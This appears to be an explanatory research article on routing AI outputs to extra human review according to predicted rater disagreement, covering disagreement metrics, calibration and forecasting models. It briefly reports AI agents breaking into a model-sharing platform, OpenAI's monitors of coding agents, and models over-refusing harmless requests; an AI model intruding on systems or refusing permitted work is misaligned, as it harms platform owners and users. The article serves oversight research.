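# Using predicted rater disagreement to decide which AI outputs need more human review

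## What does it mean to route cases by predicted disagreement?

Routing by predicted disagreement is a way to decide which AI outputs people should examine more closely. Before anyone has judged an output, a model predicts how much human raters would disagree about it. If the model predicts broad agreement, the output gets light review, often a single automatic grade. If it predicts a split, the output gets more intensive review, such as more raters, a specialist, a structured debate, or a ruling from the people who write the rating guidelines. Most of the evidence on the method comes from content moderation, data on which chatbot answers people prefer, and medical grading. Few researchers have tested it in a working system for overseeing AI.

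### Why developers ration human review

A rater is a person who judges an AI output (many papers say "annotator"). Developers rely on raters in training, where the standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, raters compare a language model's responses, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use similar judgments to help decide whether a finished model performs well enough to release and to help catch dangerous actions by a deployed system. The whole chain of automatic and human checks is the oversight pipeline.

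Language models now do much of this rating. An LLM judge is a language model that receives an output and some grading instructions and returns a verdict. The main attraction is cost. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) argues that judges supply training signals at scale and reduce dependence on expensive human labels. The quality of their verdicts also helped, and *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) traces the practice to early tests in which strong judges agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. That agreement rate is an average over many items, so it doesn't show how judges behave on the items where people disagree.

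People can read only a small share of the material that AI monitoring has to cover. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the evaluation group METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR used AI to help read them and spent roughly $400,000 on it. Developers also use AI in their routine checks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system in which one OpenAI model reads the sessions of the company's coding agents and passes suspicious ones to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers that come before any human response. These systems select cases by how suspicious they look, not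 by how much people would disagree about them.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs are too numerous for people to check one by one or too difficult for people to judge unaided. Shah and colleagues expect that human oversight will continue to take too many resources to apply to every action, and they want judges that use few resources to handle the easy cases and seek further guidance on the rest. A router needs a rule for separating easy cases from hard ones and a review budget, which is the share of items that can receive more intensive review.

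### One borderline refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a good example of a contested item. The paper compares how three human annotators and WildGuard, an automatic refusal classifier, labeled replies to XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse too readily. Any two annotators agreed on 89.7 to 95.3 percent of the replies, and WildGuard's agreement with each annotator fell within that range. But the annotators split on roughly 11 percent of the replies, which WildGuard labeled as refusals. In one of these, the model said that as an AI it could not give specific pest-control advice, but then offered general information and resources, so it is unclear whether the reply counts as a refusal.

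A developer might want to know how often a new model refuses harmless requests and have 100,000 replies to grade, including the pest-control reply. An LLM judge labels that reply a refusal. A forecasting model then uses the reply and the rating guidelines to predict that 60 percent of raters would call it a refusal. The pipeline turns each forecast into a disagreement score and ranks all the replies by score. The developer can have people review 5 percent of the replies, so the 5,000 with the highest scores go to human raters. The pest-control reply is among them, and its ten raters split six to four.

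The developer could then record the reply as six-tenths of a refusal, ask whoever wrote the guidelines to rule on partial answers, or leave the reply out of the count. Without the router, the judge's label would have stood and the reply would have counted as a full refusal. If the same labels also trained a reward model against needless refusals, training would have penalised the reply as though every reader objected to it. Such cases make up 11 percent of replies, so two models whose refusal rates differ by a few points could swap ranks depending on how the developer counts partial answers.

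### Measuring a split

The forecast in the example predicts the label distribution, which is the share of a defined rater population that would give each possible answer. For a yes/no question, the distribution is fully described by the probability that a rater answers yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability p and estimates it by the share of yes answers among the raters who saw the item. The estimate assumes that those raters represent the population. A panel of nurses and a panel of teenagers may have quite different values of p for the same reply, so a predicted level of disagreement is meaningful only for a specified population.

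Three measures turn the distribution into a single disagreement score:

- Variance is p(1 − p). It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split.
- Entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. It runs from 0 to 1 for a yes/no question.
- The share of rater pairs that differ is 2 × (yes votes) × (no votes) / n(n − 1), where n is the number of raters. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, use it because it takes account of how many people rated each case.

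For the six-to-four split, variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and entropy is 0.97 bits. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and 6 × 4 = 24 of those pairs disagree, a share of 0.53.

| Votes among ten raters | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 8–2 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 6–4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 5–5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

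All three measures put yes/no items in the same order as long as every item has the same number of raters, so a router that only ranks items can use any of them. The orders can differ when the number of raters varies. Variance computed from a few raters is too low on average. For example, two raters drawn from a population that splits 60–40 give an average variance of 0.12, half the true figure. The pair share does not have this bias, but one pair of raters still provides little evidence. Two people from that population will agree 52 percent of the time, making the item look unanimous. This matters for the HealthBench data, in which physicians judged whether a chatbot's answers to health questions met set criteria, because 94.1 percent of the cases had exactly two physicians.

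On a numerical scale, two items can have the same entropy but very different variance. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 150 mostly borderline prompts, which 100 people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. If half the raters answer 0 and half 100, entropy is 1 bit and variance is 2,500. If half answer 49 and half 51, entropy is still 1 bit but variance falls to 1. A router meant to find serious conflict should treat these two items very differently.

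None of these scores shows which side most raters took. Ni and colleagues point out that a forecast of 0.8 when the true value is 0.2 has exactly the right variance but the wrong majority. That mistake wouldn't matter for routing, since the item would go to human reviewers anyway, but a pipeline that also used the forecast as its verdict would get the answer wrong.

### Confidence is a different quantity

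A pipeline can also route cases by confidence, which is a judge's estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right or to match the human majority. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built such a router for checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave it as the confidence. Human verdicts replaced the AI's on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those 280, the human raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent, so the replacement raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

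Confidence suited the task because every sentence had a reference label, and a rater who disagreed with that label counted as wrong. The pest-control reply has no reference label. A judge might return "refusal" on all 50 runs, for a confidence of 1. If six in ten raters would also call the reply a refusal, the judge matches the majority, but its score doesn't distinguish this reply from one that all ten would call a refusal.

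Improving calibration in the usual sense does not fix this. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 60 percent of the verdicts it gives with 60 percent confidence are correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers an ideal forecaster that reproduces the human label distribution exactly. On items where raters split 60–40, this forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to the majority answer. Scored against majority labels, its accuracy is 1 and its average confidence is 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.4. A perfect forecast of disagreement therefore looks badly calibrated, and any adjustment that reduced the error would push 0.6 towards 1 and destroy the information used for routing.

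*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) remedies this by treating confidence as the probability that the judge's answer matches a label drawn at random from the annotators' distribution. If annotators split 60–40 on an item and the judge chooses the majority label, the correct confidence is 0.6, and a judge that reports 1 is overconfident by 0.4. On a yes/no question, a confidence of 0.6 converts directly into a predicted variance of 0.24. Confidence and predicted disagreement carry the same information only under a definition like this one.

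A judge can also be unsure about an item on which raters would agree. If its searches find nothing about an obscure date, it may waver between verdicts, even though every rater who found the right archive would reach the same one. Routing by the judge's confidence would send that item to human review, but routing by predicted disagreement would not. Raters can also agree on a wrong verdict, and a prediction that they will agree doesn't reveal the error.

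### Why raters split

Raters often split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found splits in 39 percent of response pairs in one preference dataset and 24 percent in another, and physicians split on 22.5 percent of HealthBench cases. These rates are not comparable because they depend on the number of raters and on what counts as a split.

Raters sometimes disagree because they lack a fact and make different assumptions about it. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases whose prompts had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2 percent of cases whose prompts had no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4 percent when the only uncertainty was an open medical question. However, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

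Unclear instructions are a separate cause of disagreement, and probably the main one with the pest-control reply. Raters can understand that reply perfectly and still differ if nobody has told them whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. Raters also make mistakes because they misread, tire, or overlook a false statement that another rater catches. They don't always agree with their own earlier ratings either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated their own finding of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53 percent of the time. To filter out carelessness, Ni and colleagues built their high-disagreement test sets from items with at least two dissenters, because a lone dissenter may have made a mistake.

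Taste explains much of the disagreement between raters in preference data. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements from two datasets by hand. The length and detail of the answers played a part in 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44 percent in the other. Errors in the answers, which some raters missed or weighed less heavily, played a part in 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

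People who want AI systems to respect more than one moral outlook are most concerned with disagreement caused by conflicting values. One prompt that divided raters in *PluriHarms* asked which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and that more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to their design, in which most of the variation lay between prompts. Even so, a demographic profile seems to be a weak guide to how a given person will rate a prompt.

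Reviewers can't tell from a 60–40 forecast which of these causes lies behind it, though a missing fact and a moral conflict need different kinds of review. A score near the middle may also reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about the raters' views (epistemic uncertainty) rather than disagreement among the raters (aleatoric uncertainty).

Routing by predicted disagreement could fail in several ways. The model may be unable to predict disagreement from an item's content, in which case the router would do no better than picking items at random. Even if the predictions are good, extra review may not improve anything, since ten raters on an item that splits people 60–40 may only confirm the split. Some contested items will score low and never reach a person, and it matters how many there are and whose objections go unheard. Because low-scoring outputs get less scrutiny, it also matters who would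 benefit from contested outputs that the model predicts will be uncontroversial.

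## How can a model be trained to forecast a split?

A model can learn to predict how raters will split on a new item by training on items paired with the votes that several people gave them. Suitable data is scarce, partly because many datasets keep only the majority label or the average score. The public version of HelpSteer2, Nvidia's collection of rated chatbot answers, left out the items on which raters disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to release the individual ratings for HelpSteer2 and a second collection, MultiPref.

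With such votes, a developer can train a model to predict the label distribution and then calculate a disagreement score from it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach. A classifier already outputs a probability for each answer, so it should be trained on the raters' actual shares, such as 60–40, rather than the majority label. A developer can also train the model to predict the disagreement score directly, or to predict each rater's vote and then count the votes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that relatively few studies forecast disagreement from text. A good early comparison of methods used medical images.

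### Predicting doctors' disagreement

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues wanted to find patients whose cases doctors would disagree about. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy. A grade of 3 or more means the patient needs to see a specialist. Doctors graded most photographs one to three times, and on more than 20 percent of them they disagreed about whether to refer the patient.

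The team compared two methods. In the first, they trained a classifier to predict the share of doctors who would give each grade, then used those shares to calculate the chance that two doctors would differ, which is 1 − Σp², where p is the share for each grade. In the second, they trained a network to predict directly whether a photograph would have high or low disagreement, with the cutoff at a score of 0.3. Training it to predict the exact score had worked poorly. This training required photographs with at least two grades, and there were too few of them for a large image network, so the team trained a small network on the classifier's internal features.

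The two methods can give very different answers when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose that photographs of a certain kind come from two groups of patients in equal numbers. The doctors also read the medical histories, and all of them give the first group a grade of 2 and the second group a grade of 3. The classifier has only the photograph and cannot tell the groups apart, so it predicts a 50–50 split. The formula gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible score for two grades, even though the doctors agree on every patient. The direct predictor learns from the disagreement on each patient, which is always zero, so it predicts zero.

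Raghu and colleagues prove the general result with Jensen's inequality. Let p be the distribution of grades that doctors would give a patient, and let U be a measure of disagreement. Averaging over all the patients whose photographs look the same to the model gives

U(average of p) ≥ average of U(p)

for any concave U, a condition that variance, entropy and the chance that two doctors differ all satisfy. The classifier method calculates the left side. The direct method estimates the right side, which is the true average disagreement. When U is the chance that two doctors differ, the gap between the sides is the variance of p across those patients, added up over the grades. In the example, each grade's share is 0 for half the patients and 1 for the other half. That gives a variance of 0.25 per grade and a gap of 0.5, so the whole of the classifier's score is error.

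The size of the overestimate varies from case to case, so it can distort a router's ranking of cases, which a constant overestimate would leave unchanged. Raghu and colleagues give an example using numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one centered on −1 and the other on 1. Labelers guess which curve each number came from, and the model receives only the number's absolute value. At 0 the labelers split evenly. At 2 they favor one curve by about 98 to 2, and at −2 they favor the other by the same margin. Without the sign, the classifier predicts 50–50 for every input, so its scores cannot rank the cases, whereas a direct predictor can recover the correct disagreement for each one.

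This argument applies less neatly to chatbot answers, because raters usually have the same text as the model. Still, a network may fail to distinguish two answers that readers find quite different, and the same averaging would then occur. Direct prediction also did better in a test where nothing was hidden. The team blurred ordinary images and gave the blurrier ones more wrong labels. Direct prediction of label disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.88 on one image set and 0.85 on another, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 for the classifier method. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contested item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

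On the eye photographs, the direct predictor scored 0.78 and the basic classifier 0.73. The team then raised the classifier's score to 0.77 by adding a similar small network and adjusting its probabilities. These changes closed about two-thirds of the gap, leaving direct prediction ahead by 0.015.

A second test used photographs that typically had more than ten grades, mostly from specialists, plus a consensus grade that three doctors reached by discussion. The direct predictor identified photographs on which the majority of individual doctors differed from the consensus fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the best classifier. The team also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were from the consensus. The direct predictor's scores matched that ranking about as well as a ranking calculated from five doctors' grades did. In this task, forecast disagreement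 was also a useful sign that an individual doctor's grade might be wrong.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Preferences between chatbot answers can't be checked against a consensus diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues studied about 10,000 pairs of answers in MultiPref, where four raters chose the better answer and marked the preference as slight or significant. They also studied about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different answers, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. The rates of 39 and 24 percent given earlier use this definition. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, and the team used these stronger splits to test forecasts.

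"Diverging Preferences" sorts the causes of rater disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear prompts, style, refusals and errors. Unclear prompts played a part in 20 percent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 22 percent in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line. Formatting played a part in 20 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32 percent in HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, 20 percent involved two refusals that differed in how they declined. Many of these causes are visible in the text, so a forecaster can learn from them.

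An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A small gap between the scores gives a probability near 50 percent, but it was a poor sign of disagreement in tests by Zhang and colleagues. When they used small gaps to identify strongly contested pairs, ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, had AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.49. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority label did not help.

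These models also give similar scores to two answers that raters agree are equally good. One model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly split, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. A router that selected the pairs with the smallest gaps would therefore select mostly ties.

To separate ties from splits, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer. The mean represents the answer's typical score and the variance represents how much raters' scores differ. During training, the difference between two answers' scores follows a normal distribution:

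r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for a rater's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. The team set it from the share of raters who called the pair a tie. They then assigned a label to each range of score differences. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. Negative differences use the same cutoffs for B. The area under the curve in each range gives the predicted share of raters who would choose that label. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far these predicted shares are from the actual ones.

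Suppose the means of two answers differ by 0.2 and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 71 percent of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 27 percent will significantly prefer A and 21 percent will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model with the same gap of 0.2 could not distinguish these cases.

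The disagreement score combines the gap and the spread:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

Lower values indicate more disagreement. The team chose the weight λ using 500 development examples. With λ = 1, the pair with small spreads scores −0.4 and the pair with large spreads scores −2.8, so the router would select the pair with large spreads first.

This model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted raters' preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did. Another model predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. The product of its probabilities for 1 and 5, used as a measure of how divisive an answer was, reached an AUROC of 0.65. These results are better than guessing, but given a contested pair and an uncontested one, a model with an AUROC of 0.62 still scores the uncontested pair as more divisive 38% of the time.

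LLM judges did not flag rater disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge chose a winner in 73.8 percent of diverging pairs and 73.1 percent of pairs on which raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner in 65.0 percent of strongly split pairs and 64.6 percent of agreed ones. It called more ties when raters agreed on a tie, but not when they were divided.

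The team also tested its forecaster on a real evaluation set, which few studies in AI oversight have done. The set, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to grade models' answers to prompts from real users. The forecaster scored answers from five leading models, and the team averaged the scores for each prompt and read the 5 percent predicted to be most divisive, about 50 prompts. In 42 percent of these, some models complied with a request that others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. Another 16 percent of the prompts were unclear. On six of the unclear prompts, a model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. The forecaster therefore helped the team find prompts where the benchmark's grades reflected an unstated policy. It is hard to say how much the ranking improved the search, though, without knowing how common such prompts are in a random sample.

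Later work has found two weaknesses in models that predict a mean and a variance. Data that records only which answer won does not determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual formula, in which the probability of preferring A to B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged. This scaling alone would not change a ranking, but in practice the predicted means and spreads remained strongly correlated, so the spread carried little separate information.

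Zhang and colleagues' cutoffs for slight and significant preferences fix the scale, which may be one reason their model did better than an earlier version trained only on which answer won. That version's AUROC was 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. Fang and colleagues instead give each answer two extra labels, for whether its quality clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84 percent chance of clearing the first and a 50 percent chance of clearing the second. Its mean quality must then be 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. If the first chance is 98 percent instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation falls to about 0.5.

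These labels weakened the correlation and made the model better at predicting preferences. With HelpSteer3 as training data, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 78.7 to as much as 83.8 percent. However, the labels came from another reward model or from LLM judges, so the spread estimated from them may not match the spread among people. The main tests measured accuracy, calibration and later training results, so they don't show whether the new spread is better at finding contested answers.

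The second weakness is that a normal distribution has only one peak. If half the raters give an answer 0 and half give it 4, the distribution peaks at 2, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible score for the answer. It does this 32 times, and the resulting scores can form two or more clusters.

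They compared the results with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, where 24 percent of answers had both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The more flexible model's predicted scores formed separate clusters for 63.2 percent of these polarized answers, but also for 37.6 percent of answers on which raters differed by at most one point. As a yes/no flag for polarized answers, clustering would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.63, close to Zhang and colleagues' result for pairs. The predicted distributions for helpfulness were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that gave every answer the same overall distribution. For correctness, the baseline was slightly better on two of three measures.

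### Predicting each rater's vote

A label distribution shows how many people would object to an answer but not who they are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) kept track of individual raters by giving a model a separate output for each one. It used 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. All 18 outputs shared the same language model, so posts that a rater had never labeled still helped the model predict that rater's votes. The disagreement score was the variance of the 18 predicted votes.

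This score tracked human disagreement better than the classifier's own probability did, and better than Monte Carlo dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output changes. But a model trained to predict the disagreement score directly did about as well as the rater-specific outputs, with a correlation of 0.47, so modeling individual raters brought no clear gain in predicting how much people would disagree. The forecasts could also be badly wrong on single posts. One post endorsed Nazism, and all the raters labeled it hateful, but only 44 percent of the predicted votes did, so a router would have treated a unanimous case as highly contested.

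Rater-specific models let a developer change the panel without collecting new labels. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained such a model in *Jury Learning*, using 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the 17,280 raters had labeled only about 20 comments, so a separate output for each rater would have had little training data. The model instead resembles a film recommendation system. It predicts a person's rating by combining representations of the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to.

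A moderator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system draws many matching juries, predicts every juror's rating, and reports the median of the juries' average ratings. It can also show how often differently drawn juries would reach the opposite verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the results changed 14 percent of the classifications. The predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

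The choice of raters can also reverse preferences between chatbot answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the expert majority and the crowd majority chose opposite winners in about one in eleven MultiPref comparisons. Both groups' votes still ranked six chatbots in the same order because the reversals canceled out. But a router handles items individually, where reversals can't cancel out. A forecaster trained on the pooled votes might predict an even split on an item where the experts all agree. If the router sent that item to an expert panel, the panel would agree unanimously and the review would not show the crowd's disagreement.

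With a rater-specific model, a developer can only choose jurors whose characteristics are in the data, and a model trained on American crowd workers can't predict well how nurses in Kenya would vote. Raters who gave few labels are also hard to model. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that some raters had never marked a particular emotion as present, so the model could not learn when those raters would do so. One remedy is to group raters who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this predicted labels better than modeling either the majority vote or each rater separately, and took less computation than modeling each rater.

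One vote per rater also leaves it unclear whether the rater would vote the same way again. If 60 percent of votes on an item are yes, it may be that 60 percent of people always vote yes and the rest always vote no, or that everyone is undecided and votes yes 60 percent of the time. In both cases, two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time. But if the same person votes twice, the two votes never differ in the first case and differ 48 percent of the time in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that subtracting the disagreement within raters from the disagreement between them gives a measure of lasting differences. This calculation requires repeat ratings from the same people, and a forecaster trained without them predicts both kinds of disagreement together.

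### Why open-ended answers are harder than eye photographs

The weakest forecasts are for the physicians' judgments in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a chatbot's response and one criterion for judging the response. Their first forecasts used simple features, such as the length of the response, the wording of the criterion and the number of physicians who graded it, and had an AUROC of 0.58. They then used a Google model to convert the full text of each case into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Forecasts from the embeddings had a lower AUROC of 0.485. On average, the embeddings of agreed and disputed cases were almost identical.

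| Source | Items | Human ratings per item | Forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Eye photographs | Usually 1–3 | Calculated from a classifier | 0.73–0.77 |
| Raghu and colleagues | Eye photographs | Usually 1–3 | Direct prediction | 0.78 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot answers | 3–5 | Ordinary reward models | 0.40–0.49 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot answers | 3–5 | Their models of the spread | 0.58–0.65 |
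| Borgohain and Mariathas | Health answers and criteria | Usually 2 | Simple text features | 0.58 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Health answers and criteria | Usually 2 | Embeddings | 0.485 |

These figures are only roughly comparable because each study defined a contested item differently. Still, the gap between eye photographs and chatbot answers is large and could have several causes.

The number of graders limits what any forecaster can score on HealthBench. With two physicians, a case counts as contested only if those two differ. If physicians were evenly divided on half of the cases and unanimous on the rest, two physicians would disagree on 25 percent of cases, near the actual rate of 22.5 percent, and even a perfect forecaster would have an AUROC of only 0.83. At the other extreme, if physicians split 87–13 on every case, pairs would disagree on about 23 percent of cases by chance,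 and a perfect forecaster would have an AUROC of 0.5. The low scores could therefore mean that the forecasts are poor or that the cases do not differ much in how divisive they are. But forecasts for the eye photographs reached an AUROC of 0.78 even though each photograph also had few grades, so a shortage of graders is probably not the whole explanation.

The methods differed too. Raghu and colleagues built their predictor on features from a network trained to grade this disease. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted simple statistical models to general-purpose embeddings and did not train a language model on the task, so a specially trained forecaster might do better. Zhang and colleagues did train an eight-billion-parameter language model on preference data, but it reached only 0.58 to 0.65. Specialized training helps, but so far it hasn't made disagreement over chatbot answers as predictable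 as disagreement over eye photographs.

The most convincing reason is that the tasks differ. Every eye photograph shows the same organ, and every doctor grades it for the same disease on the same five-step scale. A blurred image or a borderline lesion is visible in the photograph, and a network can learn which features tend to divide doctors. A HealthBench case can concern any medical topic and any of 34 criteria. Whether physicians disagree may depend on how one sentence in the response relates to one phrase in the criterion. Physicians split over the pest-control reply, for example, because it only partly refused. An embedding of the whole text mainly captures its subject, and neither the subject nor the criterion alone is much help in predicting disagreement. The criterion explained 15.8 percent of the variation in whether physicians passed a response but, depending on the method, only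 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether they disagreed.

Knowing the physicians or their field helped little in predicting disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgments, and no two of the 26 medical specialties had clearly different rates of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was highest for responses of middling quality, and using this pattern to predict disagreement gave an AUROC of 0.69. But they measured quality by the same physicians' votes, so a router could not use the pattern before collecting those votes.

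Missing information was the most useful clue available in advance. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high on prompts that other physicians had marked as ambiguous or lacking context. Prompts about unsettled medical questions showed no such increase. Physicians can apparently agree that a response handles an open question well, but they are more likely to split if they have to guess the patient's age or symptoms.

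The mark for missing or ambiguous information, used alone as a yes/no flag, would have an AUROC of about 0.61 on the 8,526 cases that have it. That is slightly higher than the AUROC of the simple text features on the full set, although the two sets of cases differ. Producing the mark took physicians' work, but a language model might be able to supply it by reading the prompt and judging whether something important is missing. This would require no training on past votes.

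## Can a language model forecast disagreement just by being asked?

A language model can also forecast disagreement without any training on raters' votes. The simplest method is to show the model an item and the rating guidelines and ask what percentage of raters would say yes. For the pest-control reply, the model might answer 60 percent, which gives a predicted variance of 0.24. A developer can instead have the model label the item many times, with enough randomness in its output for the answers to vary, and count the results. Six "refusal" labels in ten runs also give a forecast of 60 percent. A third method is to give copies of one model different points of view, or to use several different models, and treat their verdicts as votes.

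None of these methods requires the thousands of repeatedly rated items that a trained forecaster needs, so they are most attractive for new tasks, where nobody has collected such ratings yet.

### Stated percentages and repeated answers

Ni and colleagues compared stated and sampled forecasts from models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). They used five datasets. One contains posts from the social network Gab that raters labeled for hate speech. Three come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and record whether raters saw positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The fifth, from HelpSteer2, contains raters' preferences between chatbot answers. Every prompt included the dataset's original guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

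The team scored the forecasts in two ways. Variance correlation is the correlation, across items, between the actual and predicted variances. Distance is the average gap between the actual and predicted shares of raters who say yes. A set of forecasts can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the true shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40, so the second item is more contested. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.33 are off by only 0.07 each but put the items in the wrong order. Forecasts of 0.15 and 0.40 have a larger average error, 0.09, but get the order right, so a router that can send only one item to review would correctly pick the second.

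Stated percentages predicted disagreement better than sampling did. In 120 matched comparisons, they had the higher variance correlation 95 percent of the time and the smaller distance 92.5 percent of the time. On the items that divided raters most, they had the smaller distance in 98.3 percent of comparisons. Sampling, however, was usually better at predicting the majority label.

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this result. In the sampling runs, Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label. A model that always identified the majority label would give the same answer on all ten runs and so forecast no disagreement, even on items that split raters 60–40. Asking the model to answer as one randomly chosen rater might work better, but Ni and colleagues did not test that.

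A model's training matters too. Many recent models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains them to reach answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. From each dataset, they selected 200 items on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. On these items, the R1 models had the smaller distance in only 9 of 50 comparisons, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped.

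To find out why, the team read 40 cases in which R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different forecasts. In 85 percent of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and assumed that all raters would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's considered raters' different backgrounds. The ordinary models did better when the prompt told them to reason before answering, so reasoning in itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

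This weakness matters less for a router than for someone who needs accurate percentages. A router ranks all incoming items, most of which are not highly contested. On random samples of items, the R1 models' variance correlations were not significantly worse than the ordinary models'.

All the prompted models had trouble with highly contested items. The majority on these items was never larger than two-thirds, so always forecasting 50 percent would have missed by at most 17 points. The prompted models missed by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and the prompt. Misses this large show that the models often predicted a clear majority where there was none, or predicted the wrong majority. A forecaster also has to separate contested items from the rest, so it can't answer 50 percent to everything.

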